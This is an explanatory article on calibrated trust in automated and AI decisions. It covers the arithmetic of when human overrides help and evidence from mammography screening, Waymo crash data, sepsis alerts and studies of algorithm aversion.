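# Calibrated trust in machine decisions: how a society can use fallible algorithms without being harmed by their errors

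## What is calibrated trust in a machine's decision?

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that rises and falls with how well the machine performs the task at hand. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea while studying pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who worked with automatic controls. Researchers now apply it to software that reads medical scans, scores loan applications, checks benefit claims or plans routes. A "machine decision" is either a decision that a computer makes by itself or a recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Such decisions are often right but sometimes wrong, and the person using the system usually can't tell which at the time. A person who always follows the system will accept its errors, and one who always ignores it will make mistakes it would have prevented.

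People relied too much or too little on automatic systems before today's AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why they do so, opens with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

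### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is an act, so a pharmacist who dispenses the dose that software proposes is relying on the software whether or not she trusts it. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

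People may also have to rely on a system they distrust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. So a survey in which people say they distrust AI is weak evidence that they will disregard it. A general disposition to trust machines is also a weaker predictor of behaviour than one might expect. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%) when its reliability stayed constant.

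Trustworthiness is how far a system and the people who run it deserve to be relied on for a given task. Everett and colleagues distinguish it from perceived trustworthiness, the impression people form of it, and either can exist without the other. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they can't program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have.

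Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines at all, because they think genuine trust needs a trustee who can act from good will or respond to a commitment. A program can do neither, so on this view people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but cannot strictly trust it. Everett and colleagues report the objection and answer that whether people treat AI systems as if trust applied to them is a separate question, and the evidence is that they do. That seems right as far as it goes, and most questions about errors and overrides can be put in terms of reliance alone anyway.

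Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust in automation can rest: its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). Automation has no motives, as a person does, but it embodies its designers' intentions, so a benefits claimant can sensibly ask what a scoring system is for even if its scores are accurate. People weigh purpose and morality alongside performance. Everett and colleagues note that although autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers on a battlefield, people strongly disapprove of their use in strikes, largely because they see them as less moral.

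### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw the match between trust and trustworthiness as a graph, with the capability of the automation along the bottom and the user's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust equals capability, and that is calibrated trust. Overtrust lies above the line and distrust below it. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for something else: confidence calibration is a match between the confidence a system states and how often it is right, which is a property of the system and not of its user.)

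Even a person whose trust matches a machine's capability on average can use the machine badly. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a hospital runs five programs whose accuracy ranges from 60% to 99%, but its staff's confidence in each one falls between 80% and 85%. Their trust varies so little that it gives them almost no help in deciding which program to double-check.

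Lee and See also consider the specificity of trust, which is whether it fits the particular part of a system and the particular moment. Suppose a program is right about fractures 95% of the time and about pneumonia 70% of the time, and that four-fifths of its readings are for fractures and the rest for pneumonia. Overall it is right 90% of the time. A doctor who trusts every reading at 90% has perfectly calibrated trust in the program as a whole, but she trusts its fracture readings slightly too little and its pneumonia readings far too much. Her trust lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in reliability over time and across situations. If the hospital changes its scanners and the program's accuracy drops, trust with high temporal specificity drops too, while trust with low temporal specificity still reflects the long-run average.

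Overtrust and distrust are states of mind, but the harm comes from what people do. Researchers still describe that behavior with the terms Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. (In AI policy today, the word usually means malicious use instead.) Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms.

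Unlike misuse and disuse, abuse is the work of designers and managers, not operators. Designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it, so the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which matters when an institution assigns blame. If an office sends one clerk 500 machine-flagged files a day and the clerk approves them all, the clerk has misused the system, but whoever designed the job caused the misuse.

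More recent work on AI usually defines its terms for single decisions. Overreliance is following a machine decision that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Overreliance is more likely when people have automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information even when that information is correct. Underreliance is more likely when they have algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when they would accept the same advice from a person.

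Lee and See's advice to engineers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They regard completely reliable automation as unachievable, so they also want automation to be "trustable", meaning that people can form well-calibrated and specific trust in it. Automation can be trustworthy without being trustable, because the algorithm that performs best may be too complex for its operators to understand. Lee and See allow that a simpler, less capable algorithm may sometimes be the better choice, but they leave the trade-off as a question for research. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that even a perfectly safe system produces either blind acceptance or blanket rejection if no stakeholder understands it. That is probably too strong, since few passengers understand a lift and most of them rely on it about as much as they should.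 But lifts rarely fail, and a wrong credit score is much harder to notice than a stuck lift.

### When does overriding the machine help?

Someone with calibrated trust in a machine still has to compare its accuracy with their own to decide whether to follow it. A program that is right 80% of the time is a good guide for someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, but not for someone who would be right 95% of the time. People's confidence in themselves therefore matters as much as their trust in the machine, and it can be just as badly calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more confident in their own ability than in an automatic aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

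An override is a person's replacement of a machine decision with their own. Whether overrides reduce error is a matter of simple arithmetic, at least for a decision with two options, where replacing a wrong answer always gives the right one and replacing a right answer always gives the wrong one. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that a reviewer overrides, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Overrides remove errors at the rate d·e and add new ones at the rate f·(1−e). The error rate after review is e − d·e + f·(1−e), which is lower than e only if

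d·e > f·(1−e).

If a machine is wrong in 8% of 10,000 cases, following it every time gives 800 errors. A reviewer who catches half of those removes 400. If she also overrides 2% of the 9,200 correct decisions, she adds 184 errors, and the total falls to 584. If she overrides 10% of them, she adds 920, and the total rises to 1,320, which is worse than no review even though she catches just as many of the machine's mistakes. She breaks even when she overrides about 4.3% of the correct decisions.

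Dividing both sides of the inequality by f·e, we find that d/f must exceed (1−e)/e, the odds that the machine is right. The table shows how fast this minimum ratio rises as machines improve.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Break-even f, if the reviewer catches half the errors | How many times likelier an override must be on a wrong decision than on a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 8% | 4.3% | 11.5 |
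| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 999 |

A reviewer whose habits suited the machine with an 8% error rate will introduce more errors than she corrects if she keeps those habits when the rate falls to 1%. At f = 2%, she would still catch half of the 100 remaining errors, but she would add 198 of her own. As the machine improves, she has to get better at telling its wrong decisions from its right ones. Overriding less often across the board isn't enough, because d then falls along with f.

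The inequality is equivalent to requiring that more than half of all overrides be correct. In the example, 400 of 584 overrides (68%) are correct when f = 2%, and 400 of 1,320 (30%) are correct when f = 10%. An institution that eventually learns how its cases turned out can check this condition from its record of overrides alone, without estimating the machine's overall error rate.

A reviewer who can't distinguish the machine's errors from its successes has d equal to f. If she overrides one case in ten at random, the 800 errors become 1,640. Even a skilled reviewer can add errors. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, independently of the machine, and imposes her answer whenever the two disagree. She corrects 720 of the machine's 800 errors but introduces 920 new ones, leaving 1,000. To do better than the machine, she has to know when to doubt her own judgement instead of the machine's.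 This is harder with more than two options, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose leaving a machine error uncorrected is k times as bad as introducing an error by an override. Overriding then reduces the expected harm if k·d·e > f·(1−e). If k is 10, the break-even f for the machine with an 8% error rate rises from 4.3% to 43%. The reviewer with f = 10%, who raised the number of errors from 800 to 1,320, now reduces the harm from 8,000 units to 4,920. If k is one-tenth, even the careful reviewer with f = 2% increases the expected harm.

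Error rates and the harm done by each error both tend to differ between a system's possible outputs, so one should run the test separately for each output. Imagine a screening program applied to 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. It detects 90 of them, misses 10, and raises a false alarm for 99 of the 9,900 healthy people. It makes 109 errors, a rate of about 1%. But 99 of its 189 alarms are false, or 52%, while only 10 of its 9,811 all-clears are wrong, or 0.1%. Trusting every output at 99% would therefore be far too much trust for alarms and slightly too little for all-clears. If a reviewer catches half the errors of each kind and all errors are equally harmful, her break-even f is 55% for alarms and 0.05% for all-clears.

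Parasuraman and Riley had this pattern in mind when they blamed disuse on alarms whose designers ignored the base rate (how common the condition is among the cases screened). Staff who see that half the alarms are false have some reason to discount them, but dismissing a true alarm may leave a disease untreated, while acting on a false one leads to a further test. If dismissing a true alarm is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, the break-even f for alarms drops from 55% to 5.5%.

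For a single case, the rule is that a reviewer should override the machine when the probability that it is wrong, given everything she can see, exceeds 1/(1+k). This threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and about 9% when k is 10.

### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

The numbers d and f don't separate how often a reviewer overrides the machine from how well she picks the cases to override. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the action with the best expected payoff under uncertainty. The paper starts from a contradiction in the usual measurements. When a person with AI help does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, people seem to follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers count errors case by case in such experiments, they find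 that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people follow the AI too much.

In Guo and colleagues' set-up a person first forms her own prediction, then sees the AI's recommendation, then chooses between them. Where the two agree there is nothing to choose. Her reliance level is therefore the probability that she takes the AI's recommendation given that it differs from her own. They compare her payoff, B, with three payoffs of an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible inference from the information available:

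- The rational baseline, R₀, is the payoff from the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the payoff from choosing the better recommendation case by case, given the features of the case and both recommendations.
- The mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best payoff available to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but may choose the cases. She accepts the AI's recommendations where their expected advantage is largest, until she has used up the quota.

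The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that combining person and machine could add. Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, is the fraction of Δ lost by following the AI at the wrong rate. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, is the fraction lost by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a reviewer and a machine disagree on 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The machine is right in 54 of the 60 clear cases but only 16 of the 40 murky ones, and the reviewer is right in the other 24 murky cases. Always following the machine, the better blanket policy, gives 70 correct answers. An ideal decision-maker follows the machine in the clear cases and the reviewer in the murky ones, and gets 54 + 24 = 78. The ideal rate of reliance on the machine is therefore 60%.

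Suppose a reviewer follows the machine in exactly 60 cases but picks them at random. She can expect 54 correct answers. Her reliance loss is zero because she follows the machine at the ideal rate, but her discrimination loss is 24/8, three times the whole possible gain. A colleague who always defers does much better, with 70 correct answers, a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. Counting case by case, the first reviewer has 18 instances of overreliance and 28 of underreliance. A manager reading that count might well try to adjust how much she trusts the machine, when the problem is how she picks the cases.

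Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as humans. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers failed to help because they encouraged overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal rate, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the shortfall came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers should use explanations to show users where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to raise or lower their overall trust in it.

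Their reanalysis of an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews gave a different result. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and the AI doing better together than the AI alone. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw heatmaps of the words behind its decision, and a similar reliance loss. The smaller discrimination loss is puzzling because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every case. One would expect it to correct how often participants followed the AI rather than their choice of when to follow it, and Guo and colleagues offer only a presumed explanation for why it didn't.

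Another reason for caution is that almost every case in these experiments was unique, so the main estimate of the ideal decision-maker treats her as if she could have known the outcomes in advance. That inflates the benchmark and probably the discrimination loss too. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser estimate, which groups similar cases to avoid the problem, supports the same conclusions.

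The experiments they reanalysed used earlier generations of AI, and researchers have not agreed on a common measure since. Raees and Papangelis, who searched the literature up to December 2025, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but judged that the measures were still fragmented. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven simulated the AI. The framework also assumes that each decision has a right answer and an agreed payoff. Critics of calibration dispute this for many of the most important decisions. Applying the framework also requires a record of what the person would have decided alone. An office that shows its reviewers the machine's recommendation before they form a view has no such record, so it cannot work out which of the two losses it is suffering.

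## What is lost when people reject a good algorithm?

How much is lost when people reject an algorithm depends on who would decide in its place. A breast-screening programme that uses AI and misses one cancer in five still misses fewer than pairs of radiologists working without AI, who miss about one in four. A claimed benefit therefore means little unless readers know who the algorithm was compared with and what outcome was measured. Who measured it also matters, because some of the best-known figures come from companies that sell the algorithm.

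### Experts, formulas and exceptions

Decades before modern AI, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast (*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, 1954). In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines it by fixed rules, often just as a weighted sum. Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared the two on outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending after parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

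Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, compared the predictions of formulas and experts across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. In many of the studies, the two were about equally accurate. An organisation that rejects the formula in such cases mostly loses the time its experts spend making predictions the formula could have made.

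Most of these studies compare an expert with a formula, so they don't show how well an expert would do if she saw the formula's answer and departed from it only with good reason. Meehl himself described a case where she clearly should depart from it. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. However, people may see such exceptions in many cases where there are none.

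In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs and introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could overrule the test. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a better-rated applicant went without an offer. If managers made exceptions because they had information that the test didn't capture, those who made many exceptions should have ended up with hires at least as good as those of managers who made few.

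Introducing the hiring test lengthened new workers' average stay by about 15%, but workers hired by managers who often overruled the test left sooner than those hired by managers who had similar applicants and rarely overruled it. Applicants with the higher, green rating whom a manager passed over and hired later also stayed longer than the yellow-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Managers were not randomly assigned to workplaces, so some of the difference could arise because managers made more exceptions at workplaces that people were keen to leave. A long stay is also not the same as good work, although the economists found no sign, where they had data on output, that exceptions raised productivity. The result is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often, though it doesn't show that they should never have overruled it.

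### What AI added to breast screening

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, examined a similar question in medicine, with AI assisting the experts instead of replacing them. Researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

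*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, and gave radiologists 44% less reading to do. A programme that rejected the system would therefore have found 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women and used far more of its radiologists' time.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't by itself show that screening works better. A more telling measure is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one (or within two years of a woman's last screen). In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without,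 a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

The result is compatible with a fall of a third or a rise of nearly a fifth. ecancer, a cancer news site, nevertheless reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this outcome and was probably somewhat better. The group screened with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present those counts as descriptive only.

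Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of healthy women whom it clears, stayed at 98.5%. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is less independent of the detection figures than it looks. Dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers closely reproduces the higher figure (6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%). Sensitivity therefore rises just as much when screening finds an extra cancer that would never have caused symptoms as when it finds one that would have killed.

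AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have been found. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether the panel is right. It is more certain that AI reduces radiologists' work, even if some of the time this frees must eventually go towards keeping doctors who rely on AI from losing their skills.

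### Driverless taxis and human drivers

No randomised trial has tested driverless taxis, so researchers compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the largest set of crash and mileage figures. The main independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

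| | Waymo's own analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human comparator | Passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | All vehicles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways |
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | Not among the headline figures | 68% lower (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles) |
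| Crashes with any injury | 82% lower (0.67 against 3.77) | 81% lower (0.28 against 1.49) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower (0.01 against 0.21) | No separate rate |

The two analyses agree closely on the percentage reduction in injury crashes, but their injury rates for human drivers differ by a factor of 2.5. This is partly because Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Teoh and colleagues instead read Waymo's crash reports and leave out incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, which removes minor injuries from Waymo's count too. It is reassuring that such different methods arrive at nearly the same percentage.

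Teoh and colleagues' study was not fully independent, however, because they had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on operators' own accounts of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows why the wording of those accounts matters. A language model that Jang used to classify reports from all operators recognised only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes. In the more serious of these, driverless cars ran into others about one-eighth as often as others ran into them, whereas human drivers hit others from behind as often as they are hit. Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo cars seldom rear-end anyone thus doesn't depend on the operators' wording.

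Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody on board, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That percentage concerns injuries per crash, so one can't subtract it from the reduction in injury crashes per mile. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is also 82% below the human one, so empty cars can't explain most of the advantage.

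Both analyses compare these taxis with the average driver, a figure that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a city is safer with the taxis than without them, provided that they replace ordinary driving. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take one would need a different figure. Waymo's record also does not show how safe its competitors are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other operators must report crashes but not mileage, so their crash rates are impossible to know. Even Waymo's advantage in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and it had no advantage in Austin, where it had driven little.

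People care most about deaths, but there is less evidence on deaths than on any other outcome. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in their 50 million miles. They had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test on deaths alone. At least one person has since died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on tucson.com, describes the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another car.

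### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the policy institute RAND asked how safe driverless cars should be before a government allows their sale. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model calculates each year's road deaths from the miles travelled, driverless cars' share of those miles, and the death rate of each kind of car, then adds them up. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars would be introduced, adopted and improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

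Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that introducing the vehicles early could prevent thousands more deaths over 15 years than waiting, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and all the long-term ones.

That unanimity follows largely from the study's assumptions. If a driverless car is always safer than the car it replaces, every mile it drives saves lives on average, and an earlier start means more miles. Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars improve faster once they are on the road. Under these assumptions, waiting can save more lives only if an early start causes some harm later.

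A simple calculation shows how much damage a public backlash would have to do to make waiting the better choice. It assumes that human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and that driverless cars take over another 2% of all miles each year once they are on sale. The cars start out 10% safer than people and improve steadily until they are 90% safer after ten years, whether or not anyone is using them. This last assumption favors waiting, because it ignores any faster learning from early deployment. An early serious crash might turn the public against the cars, so the table includes two cases where that happens.

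| Policy and what follows | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Start now, with no setback | 324,000 |
| Start now; a crash after year 5 halves the growth in use from then on | 208,000 |
| Wait ten years, then start at 90% safer | 151,000 |
| Start now; a crash after year 5 takes all the cars off the road for ten years | 91,000 |

Starting early is still better than waiting if a crash halves later growth. It is worse if the crash leads to a ten-year ban, but the chance of such a ban would have to exceed about 74% for waiting to be the better choice, even if waiting carried no risk of a backlash. Experience so far suggests smaller setbacks. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. But each crash shut down only one company's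 programme, and Waymo kept expanding.

In this calculation, only 29,000 of the 324,000 lives are saved in the first ten years, so the cars' initial safety hardly affects the total. If the cars began 50% more dangerous than human drivers and still reached 90% safer by year ten, they would cause about 830 extra deaths in the first three years and save some 316,000 lives over the whole period. The argument for releasing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers therefore also supports releasing cars that are much more dangerous than human drivers, as long as one trusts the forecast of improvement. Most people would want a stronger justification for those 830 deaths than a forecast, particularly as the victims would mostly be different people from those saved later.

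Even a fleet that is safer on average can shift harm from one group to another. Suppose that of every 1,000 people killed by human driving, 800 are in vehicles and 200 are on foot or on bicycles. A fleet that killed 660 and 240 over the same distance would be 10% safer overall but 20% more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to ride in it. The breakdown of Waymo's figures therefore matters as much as the total. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than for human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be well below the human one or several times as high. Waymo's own data, which are newer and larger, show 9 cyclist injury crashes, where 65 would be expected at the human benchmark rate, and a similar shortfall for pedestrians. These data give no sign that the average hides harm to either group, though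 an independent check would be welcome.

The early policy also depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), RAND's press release, cites earlier research finding that proving safety on the road before deployment would take decades or longer. At the fatal-crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a fleet would have to drive about 16 billion miles, nearly 60 times Waymo's total, to have an even chance of demonstrating a 10% reduction. A regulator has to judge from injuries and airbag deployments instead, and by those measures Waymo has already passed the 75% mark on the streets it serves. Whether to admit barely better cars is therefore no longer the practical question for Waymo, though it still is for operators that publish no mileage.

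### A benefit that shrank in use

Followers of the argument from lost lives can go wrong by taking the promised benefit as given. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

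Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of 2,552 cases of sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of those 843, so the model found one patient they hadn't treated in time for every 38 stays with an alert. A doctor who ignored these alerts gave up much less than if the model had performed as well as its developer reported.

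In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's sepsis model using its scores from different parts of the hospital stay. With scores from the whole stay, the model's AUC was 0.87. This fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance with only those from before clinicians began acting on their own suspicions. The staff already suspected much of what the model appeared to predict. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

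Other sepsis warnings have done better. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a system called TREWS at five American hospitals and found that, after adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. But clinicians may confirm alerts faster when cases are clearer or wards are better staffed, and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. Arabi and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence with a randomised trial on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, in which electronic screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15% relative to wards without it. Their alert used no machine learning, only a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, which is statistical prediction in Meehl's sense.

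## How do people learn which machines to trust?

People learn which machines to trust mainly by seeing how the machines' advice turns out. They may abandon a good system after seeing it make a mistake, or follow a bad one for years because they never find out that it was wrong. Experiments have produced both outcomes, depending largely on what the participants saw.

### Aversion and appreciation

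In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, and tied their pay to the future accuracy of whichever they chose. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts beforehand had less confidence in it than the others did and were less likely to choose it over a human who was worse at the task. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

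Some loss of confidence after a mistake is reasonable. Suppose a manager is as confident in a forecasting program as if she had seen it get 18 of 20 forecasts right. One more mistake should lower her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 86%, or 18 in 21. The same mistake should lower her estimate of an equally trusted human forecaster by the same amount. The program will repeat a mistake that a person might correct, but this is a weak reason for people to judge it more harshly if they have already seen it do better overall, since its record includes the mistakes it repeats.

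Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made numerical estimates, received advice and could then revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from other people. The two findings are compatible because these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may expect so much of algorithms that ordinary errors disappoint them.

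Giving people some control over an algorithm makes them more forgiving of its errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, and could earn money for accuracy. They were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This remedy is easy to apply, and tightly limiting the adjustments also limits the harm that bad ones can do. But control would presumably make people more willing to use a poor algorithm too, so it increases reliance without improving calibration.

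### What two meta-analyses average over

Researchers have since compared people's responses to AI and to humans hundreds of times, and two meta-analyses from 2025 pool the results. Both use Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. Negative values mean aversion to AI.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle et al., 2025) found that people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans on average (d = −0.21). If one response to each were drawn at random, the response to the human would be more favourable about 56% of the time. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) instead divided its results by how people see the decision in question.

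| | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 442 effects from 163 studies, 82,078 participants | 440 effects, 76,142 participants |
| What the effects measure | Preferences between AI and humans | Consumers' feelings, judgements and behaviour towards AI |
| Main result | d = 0.27 where people see AI as more capable than humans and personal treatment as unnecessary; otherwise d = −0.50 | d = −0.21 on average |
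| When the sign changes | When both of those conditions hold | No clear reversal, but aversion is close to zero in the most recent years |
| Robots compared with disembodied algorithms | More favourable responses | Less favourable responses |

Qin and colleagues covered 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT's article on their work, *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud or sorting large datasets. They tend to resist it for others, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise what is particular about them.

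An overall average depends heavily on which decisions researchers happened to study. With Qin and colleagues' two figures, the average would be −0.21 if 38% of comparisons met both conditions and about zero if 65% did. Zehnle and colleagues' results vary so much that a new comparison could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. Their average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards, but their collection ends in 2023, so it includes little research on today's chatbots. Only 13 of their 440 effects concern robots, so the disagreement about robots shouldn't count for much.

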